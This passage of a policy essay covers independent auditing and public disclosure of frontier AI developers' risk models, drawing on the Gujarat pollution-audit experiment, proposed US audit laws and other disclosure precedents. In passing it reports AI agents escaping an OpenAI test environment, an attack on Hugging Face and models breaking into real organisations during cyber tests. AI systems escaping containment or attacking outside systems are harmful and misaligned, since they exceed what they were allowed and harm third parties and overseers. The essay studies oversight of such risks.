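A developer could therefore do well in both the testing and the compliance audit and still have a bad risk model. Suppose the testers confirm the 15% and the compliance auditor finds that the developer kept every promise, but the true chance of a $1 billion loss is 10% per intrusion instead of 2%. The expected number of such losses is then 0.75 a year, five times what the developer reported.

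### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The court added safeguards that seemed strict: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

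The system worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, and some auditors evidently never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010:

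- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

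Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants that had stayed under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
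| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. That estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, since its margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.4. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's practice of mostly reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

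Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor profits from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the readings.

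### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries, but one lesson seems fairly safe to apply to AI. Certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification did little good while the plants chose and paid their auditors. A state that registers AI auditors but still lets developers choose and pay them would repeat that mistake.

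Rechecking is harder to copy from pollution audits to AI risk models. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument measures a 2% chance of a billion-dollar loss. A second team could still repeat parts of the audit by interviewing the same experts separately, rereading a sample of test transcripts or rerunning the risk model without seeing the first auditor's answer. Large gaps between the teams' results would be informative. But two honest teams might also disagree by a factor of ten, so cutting an auditor's pay for every gap would encourage auditors to agree with one another.

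The size of the market is a bigger obstacle. Frontier AI has a handful of clients and few qualified auditors, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. Suppose only three firms can audit frontier developers. If one has a financial stake in a developer and another has just hired that developer's former head of safety, only one firm is left to assign. Losing a client would also hurt these auditors more. A firm with five clients would lose a fifth of its income, whereas each Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year.

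These conditions strengthen the case for central payment, even where random assignment is impractical. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, choose the auditors and keep each in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Auditors would need that time at an AI company. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough.

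Even if auditors were paid centrally, their employees who hope to get a job at the developer would still have a reason to be lenient.

The last difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could close plants after a bad report, which is why they cleaned up. American state attorneys general have no such power over a developer with a poor risk assessment, so more honest audits might produce better information without making AI models much safer.

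### Government institutes and state laws

A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their auditors, because the government chooses its staff and taxpayers pay them. Such institutes have mainly tested AI models so far, but they could also review risk models, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers. Their weakness is that developers can usually decide what to show them and when.

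California has chosen to build a market of private auditors. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on how auditors should assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on who may act as an auditor. Neither bill requires developers to commission an audit.

AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with a client during the audit, or take on a client if a financial or other tie could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed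 them in the previous 12 months. These waiting periods would have directly addressed the problem of auditors hoping for a job with a client, but the summary of the final text no longer mentions them.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to develop the standards auditors use, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The version before legislators in July had two levels of standard, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The lower one covered compliance with state law. For the higher one, auditors would have judged whether an AI system's risk was appropriate given the likelihood and severity of possible harms. This higher assessment is close to auditing a risk model, but that version didn't require any developer to seek it.

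Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to arrange an independent audit every year from January 2028. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill's wording, says the act also has rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia has only told a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed audit terms. The July text of the bill creates two kinds of audit, depending on company size.

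A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially followed its own framework.

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuous assessment. This organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, including the probability and size of both. An assessor could hardly do that without a risk model,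 so the bill provides a better legal basis for auditing one than the state laws do. The assessment would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

At least every six months, the licensed organisation would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before the government saw them. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

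But each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. If Commerce approved several approaches, some stricter than others, a developer could hire the most lenient organisation, much as the plants in Gujarat did. The bill offers some protection against this. Commerce could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, similar to the rechecks in Gujarat. Commerce would also have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

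OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside review.

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. Under it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models and report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June, under which developers would themselves engage the evaluators and so would normally pay them.

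The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes that framework at length. An evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and could question the company. It would then publish a review of the report's rigour and say whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of the overall risk. This proposal comes closest to the audit described above, because the evaluator has to take a position on the developer's conclusion. Its weakness is again that the developer hires the evaluator. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it might displace the Illinois audits.

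### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn about a near miss within days. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have asked what the escapes in May meant for the company's risk estimates, well before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

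The nearest precedent is the six-day investigation after the attack, which METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's invitation. Evaluators embedded under a voluntary pledge would also depend on the company's goodwill, because the company agrees the terms and can end the arrangement.

Long contact may also make evaluators sympathetic to the company they check. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat result is somewhat reassuring, since the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not apply to evaluators who spend every day with a company's safety team. A regulator would therefore do well to rotate evaluators and require them to report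 to someone outside the company. The evaluators would at least not work for the company they check, unlike the Boeing staff who certified aircraft for the FAA.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who receives the findings | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Government and developer | Developer stays responsible for its model |
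| California register | Client, from registered auditors | Client | By contract | Client | Auditor can lose registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
| Illinois annual audit | Developer | Developer | Set by the act | Developer, with some publication | Developer faces state penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Records, staff and systems, under security rules | Developer, then redacted copies to officials and the public | Immunity clause does not cover this auditor |
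| FRONTIER Act, licensed organisation | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer, presumably | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce Department and developer together, then a redacted public copy | Almost complete immunity for the organisation |
| Anthropic's draft and framework | Developer, from registered evaluators | Developer, presumably | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers to questions | Public review, with urgent warnings to Commerce | Evaluator must protect confidential information |
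| Embedded evaluators | Company, by agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

Under every private scheme, the company still chooses its auditor. Congress could change this by building on the FRONTIER Act, which already has the Commerce Department collect a fee from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. The department could collect audit fees in the same way, then assign a licensed organisation to audit each developer.

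### What went wrong with outside testing in 2026

Outside testing can cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which were meant to measure how dangerous the models were without letting them do damage. It later halted external cyber evaluations.

Anyone who runs such tests therefore needs a risk model too, with its own escape scenarios. The contract should say who checks that the test network is isolated, who watches the AI model and who can stop the test. Reviewing a risk model carries much less of this danger, because most of the work is reading records, questioning staff and repeating calculations. It therefore makes sense to continue those audits even when tests have to stop.

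In 2026 the United States temporarily blocked early access for the UK AI Security Institute. A foreign institute evidently needs permission from the developer's government as well as from the developer, and can lose it for political reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. A legal right of access would solve this problem for an institute in the developer's own country, but a foreign government would have to make access a condition of selling in its market or rely on an agreement between governments.

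### Do audits give false comfort?

Critics worry that a signed report will persuade people that an AI model is safe when the auditor had no reliable way to tell. The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument against AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and said that a register without them would "breed distrust". SB 813 partly addresses this by setting up a process for writing standards, but good standards will take time to produce.

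Supporters often point to financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had approved the energy company Enron's accounts, as a sign of how much auditors have to lose. The case also supports the critics, because Arthur Andersen had its reputation at stake for years and still approved the accounts, and investors relied on its signature until the fraud came out.

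Auditors could reduce false comfort by reporting a risk model's uncertainty and gaps instead of simply passing it. In the example, an auditor might report that the developer's estimate is 0.15 losses a year, that other defensible assumptions give between 0.05 and 0.6, and that nobody has modelled theft of the AI model. A regulator could not mistake that report for a guarantee. The FRONTIER Act helps by requiring licensed organisations to describe any material limit on what they could see. Without auditors, the public would have only the developer's own estimate, which deserves even less trust than an audited one.

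The bill's immunity clause is harder to defend. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost money could not sue it at all, even over a deliberately false report. The sponsors have a reason to offer some protection, because a small auditor could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and few would enter the market if they faced one. But a cap on damages would also solve that problem, and auditors would still risk losing money as well as their licences.

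### Can auditors keep secrets?

Developers fear that auditors will leak trade secrets, or that spies will find it easier to steal information from an audit firm than from an AI company. Both fears are reasonable, because an auditor with several clients would learn how competitors work, and its files would list each company's weak points.

For the yearly audit, the FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting a developer keep the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits are tolerable for a compliance audit, which mostly involves comparing records with promises. They could seriously hinder an audit of a risk model, because the auditor has to change the assumptions and run the calculation again. The bill is stricter with developers in their dealings with the licensed organisations, requiring any security rules to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored". A sensible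 compromise would be to let the auditor rerun the risk model on a computer at the developer's office and take away only the results.

To check the 50 attempts, the 15% and the 2%, an auditor needs the evidence behind each figure, but does not usually need secrets such as a copy of the AI model or the recipe for training it.

Some scenarios are dangerous in themselves, such as a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a virus. Few private auditors should hold that material. The FRONTIER Act lets a licensed organisation subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, who must follow the same confidentiality rules. For the most sensitive scenarios, security-cleared staff at a government institute could do the work and give the main auditor only their estimate and its range.

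## Should the results be public?

Most of the results should be public. People outside the company have good reasons to see the method, the final estimate with its uncertainty, the auditor's opinion and the decision that followed. They have less need to see detailed attack scenarios, which could help attackers. Existing AI laws require developers to publish their procedures and a summary of their findings, but none requires them to publish a numerical estimate of risk.

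### What there is to publish

In the audited version of the invented example, the developer estimates 0.15 large losses a year, and the auditor finds that other defensible assumptions give between 0.05 and 0.6. A developer could publish or withhold six parts of that result separately:

| Part | In the example | Main reason to publish | Main reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Attempts × success rate × chance of a large loss | Outsiders can find errors | Developers may game a method that a regulator wrote |
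| Scenarios | How criminals would use the AI model at each step | Outsiders can notice missing ones | Details help attackers |
| Input estimates | 50 attempts, 15% and 2% | Outsiders can try their own figures | Trade secrets and candour |
| Final estimate | 0.15 a year, with a range of 0.05 to 0.6 | Comparison between developers, and consent | People may misread it |
| Audit opinion | Nobody has modelled theft of the AI model | Readers learn how far to trust the estimate | Staff may be less open with the auditor |
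| Decision | Release with extra safeguards | Consent | Very little |

To scrutinise a risk model, outsiders need its method and as many of its inputs as possible. Critics could attack the error bounds in the Reactor Safety Study because the study and its appendices were public.

If the risk estimate and the decision are published, people can object, vote accordingly or refuse to buy the product. They don't need to know how an attack would work to do any of this. Publication still falls short of consent, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe.

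Publication could make developers less candid, which is a stronger objection than it first appears. Staff who expect newspapers to report their worst estimate may write down a lower one. Publication could also put honest developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two AI models are equally dangerous, but one developer reports 0.3 losses a year and the other reports 0.1. Customers and journalists would probably blame the first developer. An auditor who checks both estimates could reduce this problem, but a developer would still gain from a low estimate that the auditor could not disprove.

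Withholding one part is also harder than it sounds, because a reader can sometimes work it out from the others. If the developer publishes the 0.15, the 50 attempts and the 2% but blacks out the success rate, anyone can recover it:

$$\frac{0.15}{50 \times 0.02} = 15\%$$

A developer with a good reason to hide the success rate would have to withhold another input as well, or give only a range for the total.

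### Worst cases at chemical plants

American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must write risk management plans. Each plan contains an "off-site consequence analysis" of a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the plant generally assumes that the contents of its largest vessel escape within ten minutes. It then works out how far away the gas would still be dangerous and how many people live within that distance. The analysis is deterministic, so the plant need not estimate how likely the release is.

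The first plans were due on 21 June 1999. FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* recounts fears that publishing parts of them would expose plants to terrorism. A national collection of the plans' analyses would let a terrorist rank targets by the number of people within reach. On 5 August President Clinton signed U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which closed most public access to the analyses for a year. The government used that year to assess the danger and write permanent rules, according to a fact sheet from the EPA, the federal environmental agency.

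Those rules still allow some access. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* reports that anyone can read the analyses in 55 federal reading rooms, but visitors cannot photocopy them or take them away, and can see the files of at most ten plants a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to read the files of 10,000 plants. Local emergency planners can also use the analyses. The 1999 law provided for qualified researchers to receive them as long as they do not pass them on, and it required plants to hold a public meeting by February 2000.

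This was sensible because a neighbour needs to know about one plant, while a terrorist would want to compare thousands. But few people will travel to a federal office to read a file they cannot copy.

The reading-room rules would not work for a detailed AI attack scenario. A chemical plant's analysis mostly gives the size of the harm, while a scenario for making a virus might explain how to cause it, and someone could learn that from a single reading. The public version of such a scenario should give the type of attack and its estimated harm but leave out the steps.

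### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Every June the Federal Reserve publishes its stress test results, including each large bank's projected losses, revenues and capital ratios, so investors can compare the banks. This is a good precedent for publishing comparable risk estimates from AI developers, though the Federal Reserve makes the bank estimates itself.

The Federal Reserve was much slower to publish its models. From 2019 it described their structure and listed the main variables, but not in enough detail for a bank to calculate its own result. The banking industry complained that the tests were unpredictable and sued in 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal covering all 21 of its component models, and posted their equations, variables and coefficients online.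 It expected outsiders to suggest improvements, banks to plan better and investors to judge banks' risks more accurately.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, had promised to end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

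Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, had set out his reasons when the board first voted on the proposal:

- Banks could buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, or take out hedges just for the test.
- Banks will object to every assumption that raises their capital requirements and ignore the ones that are too lenient, so years of public comment will push requirements down.
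- Banks may stop developing their own view of risk and copy the official one, which Barr called a "model monoculture".
- The Federal Reserve cannot take back a model once it has published it.

Barr also calculated that changes to three groups of models in the same package, apart from any effect of disclosing them, would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to another model to offset much of that. According to Barr, the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. Nobody can measure the increase yet, because the final rules are only two months old.

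The gaming argument is weaker when AI developers write their own risk models. A bank can learn from the Federal Reserve's equations because the Federal Reserve wrote them, but an AI developer already knows every assumption in its own risk model. Publishing that model would inform outsiders without giving the developer a new way to cheat. The argument is much stronger for materials that belong to the regulator or auditor, such as unused test questions or an independent estimate of the success rate. If developers saw the test questions first, they could train their AI systems to do well on those questions alone.

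Barr's worry about a monoculture applies more directly to AI. Once a regulator accepts one company's estimate of a 2% chance of a large loss, other companies can easily copy that figure, whether or not it suits their models. To reduce this risk, the regulator could collect every developer's own estimates before publishing any of them.

### Reactor secrets after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC began withholding documents it had previously published. The NRC's *Criteria to Be Used When Deciding Whether to Withhold Information* told staff to limit the release of plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault. Its examples included material from plant owners' searches for severe-accident weaknesses.

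In 2004 the commissioners told staff to go further and withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. The staff's reply, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors From Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004), separated several kinds of risk information. Staff had never withheld numbers that rank how much each safety system matters, because they would not help an attacker. There was a stronger case for withholding lists of the exact combinations of equipment whose loss would damage the core, but such lists were already public, so staff planned to withhold only those that came from security work. Drawings showing where the equipment is could stay secret.

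Reyes also gave reasons for openness that apply well beyond nuclear power. American law lets the public take part in licensing a reactor, which people cannot do meaningfully without information about the plant. Tight secrecy could also make a plant less safe if its staff shared less information with one another.

The secrecy did not always work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NBC News reported that files the NRC had pulled from its website were still available in public libraries. Before withholding an AI scenario, a regulator should check whether the same information is already in a published paper.

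The NRC's policy of withholding information also covered too much. *NRC Restores Public Access to Information* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that for nearly a decade the NRC withheld everything that plant owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, learned of the policy only in July 2014. He and several groups asked the NRC to change it, and the NRC had restored access by September 2015.

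The most troubling case was the Oconee plant in South Carolina, downstream of the Jocassee Dam. In June 2010 the NRC sent the plant's owner a formal letter about the danger of flooding if the dam failed. The following April, five weeks after flooding caused three meltdowns at Fukushima, NRC staff held a public meeting near Oconee about the plant's performance. They did not mention the letter, according to *Lying to the American Public about Nuclear Safety* (2015), a presentation by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In a message in the NRC's files, a writer evidently on its staff argued that the dam made core damage at Oconee ten times as likely as at a typical American plant of the same type, and a major release about 100 times as likely.

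Those figures are one person's claim, and the NRC had a plausible security reason for its silence, since an attacker might target a dam. But people living nearby could have used the estimate to demand a flood wall or plan an evacuation without knowing how to break the dam. The NRC could have told them the flood risk was unusually high while keeping the engineering details secret.

### Florida's hurricane models

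Florida has faced a very similar problem with hurricane models, which private companies build and guard as trade secrets, and which insurers use to justify their home insurance prices. The state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to review these models, and insurers may use only models the commission has accepted when they ask the state to approve their rates, according to InsurerBrain's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*.

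The commission publishes its standards, which cover meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computer science. Modelling companies submit long documents that describe how their models meet each standard, and the commission posts these on its website. Its team of specialists examines the software and data more closely. The commission discusses trade secrets in closed sessions and does the rest of its review in public. On 2 June 2011, for example, it planned a two-hour closed session before it reviewed that day's models, according to the Florida law firm Colodny Fass.

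Outsiders can therefore read a description of the method and many test results, but not the software or all the data. The legislature has chosen to keep the trade-secret exemption that allows this. A committee proposed saving it from repeal in 2019 (Florida Senate's *OGSR/Hurricane or Flood Loss Models* (2019)), and it was still in the state's statutes in 2025.

Because some Floridians were unhappy that they could not check the private hurricane models, the legislature commissioned a public one in 2001. A team led by Shahid Hamid at Florida International University built it over several years (PropertyCasualty360's *Public hurricane model online* (2006)). The public model must pass the same review as the private ones (Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*). State officials can compare an insurer's figures with the public model's even when the private model's software stays secret.

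The commission can also withdraw its approval. After Risk Management Solutions reported an error in one of its models, the commission voted to invalidate that submission, according to a later report from Colodny Fass. The company found the error itself, so the case is better evidence that a reviewer can act on a reported error than that publishing documents helps people find errors.

Florida is probably the best of the four precedents for AI. A regulator could publish the standard for AI risk models, make developers publish most of their submissions and discuss the sensitive parts in private. It could also pay a university to maintain a public risk model. The cybercrime models by Murray and colleagues are an early version of such a model, since anyone can read their steps and estimates. The main difference is that Florida's reviewers can compare a model with decades of data on storms and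 insurance claims, while an AI regulator would have such data only for the more frequent steps, such as break-ins.

### Protecting people who report mistakes

Risk models also need reports from people who have made mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation. NASA removes their names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may also waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots might not trust the FAA, which can take away their licences.

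Congress has also barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that airlines provide voluntarily, if disclosure would discourage them from sending more. ICAO's standards likewise require countries to protect safety reports. These rules protect the people and companies who report safety problems, and researchers can still use the facts with the names removed.

California has copied part of this arrangement. Reports of critical AI safety incidents are exempt from its public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without naming the companies. There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one had the incident, especially if the press has already covered it.

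This protection would be useful for near misses, such as the agents that reached the internet from OpenAI's test environment in May 2026. An engineer is more likely to report a near miss if the report cannot be published under her name. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Companies should not be able to use the protection to hide a high risk estimate in an incident report. It should cover who reported the event and what they said, but the resulting change in the risk estimate should stay public.

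### What AI developers have to disclose

The EU and the three American states all divide information between the public and officials:

| Rule | Public | Officials only | Must the public text include a numerical estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework and Model Reports | No |
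| California SB 53 | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, and disclosures when a developer releases a model | Summaries on internal use | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, and some information from audits | Summaries on internal use | No |

The EU Code requires the public summary of a Model Report to describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The condition "where needed" also gives signatories room to publish very little, because the Code does not specify who decides what is needed.

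The three state laws make publication a firmer duty. Under SB 53, the developer's report on a new model must also state how far outside evaluators took part in the risk assessment. But before passing the bill, the legislature removed assessments of internally used models from the disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the state instead, according to an official California State Assembly analysis. The public will therefore learn little about the kind of risk that led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which one of the models was an internal prototype.

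In New York, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. It must normally send its confidential summary on internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The state attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, so New York may have more staff to notice a missing document.

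Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond these legal summaries by assessing the company's overall level of risk. But developers have mostly stated such conclusions in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic did in its 2025 report on sabotage.

A developer that distrusts its estimate of catastrophic risk could still publish predictions for the steps in its risk model that people can check, such as one escape per 1,000 tests of its agents. After several years of such predictions, outsiders would know which developers tend to guess low.

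Opinion on these transparency laws is divided. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague agreement, and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. That doubt is reasonable, because publication works only if some of its readers can act on it, and the state attorneys general mostly cannot.

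### Who decides what to black out?

The obvious compromise is to give different groups different levels of access. The public would get the method, the final estimate with its range, the auditor's opinion, the decision and a list of the scenarios by type. The regulator and the auditor would get everything. Vetted researchers could study the inputs and most of the scenarios on a secure computer, under a duty of confidentiality.

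This arrangement has precedents. The chemical-safety law gives access to qualified researchers, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Under that act, a public authority decides who qualifies, so a company cannot exclude researchers just because they criticize it. AI developers should not choose which researchers get access either.

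The weak point is the decision about what to redact, which California's SB 53 leaves to the developer. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York also permits redactions and requires developers to keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve each redaction, though the law firm ZwillGen warns companies that too many could undermine their disclosures.

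Suppose the developer in the example publishes "0.15 losses a year" and blacks out the range of 0.05 to 0.6 as a trade secret. A reader would think the risk was safely below the threshold of 0.2. The attorney general could ask for the full text, but might never have a reason to, because the range that would have raised suspicion is blacked out.

Letting the regulator decide what to publish would remove the commercial motive for secrecy, but Oconee and the decade of withheld fire-safety files show that a public agency can also hide too much. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing a dangerous document but usually face no penalty for withholding a harmless one.

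Dividing the decision about what to redact would be safer. The developer could propose redactions, and the auditor, who has the full text, could state publicly whether any of them would change a reader's view of the risk. A regulator could settle disputes, and each redaction could expire after two years unless the developer justified it again. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its approach on the motto "trust but verify". So far, California mainly trusts developers on redactions, since the full text can stay in a developer's files for five years without anyone outside the company reading it.
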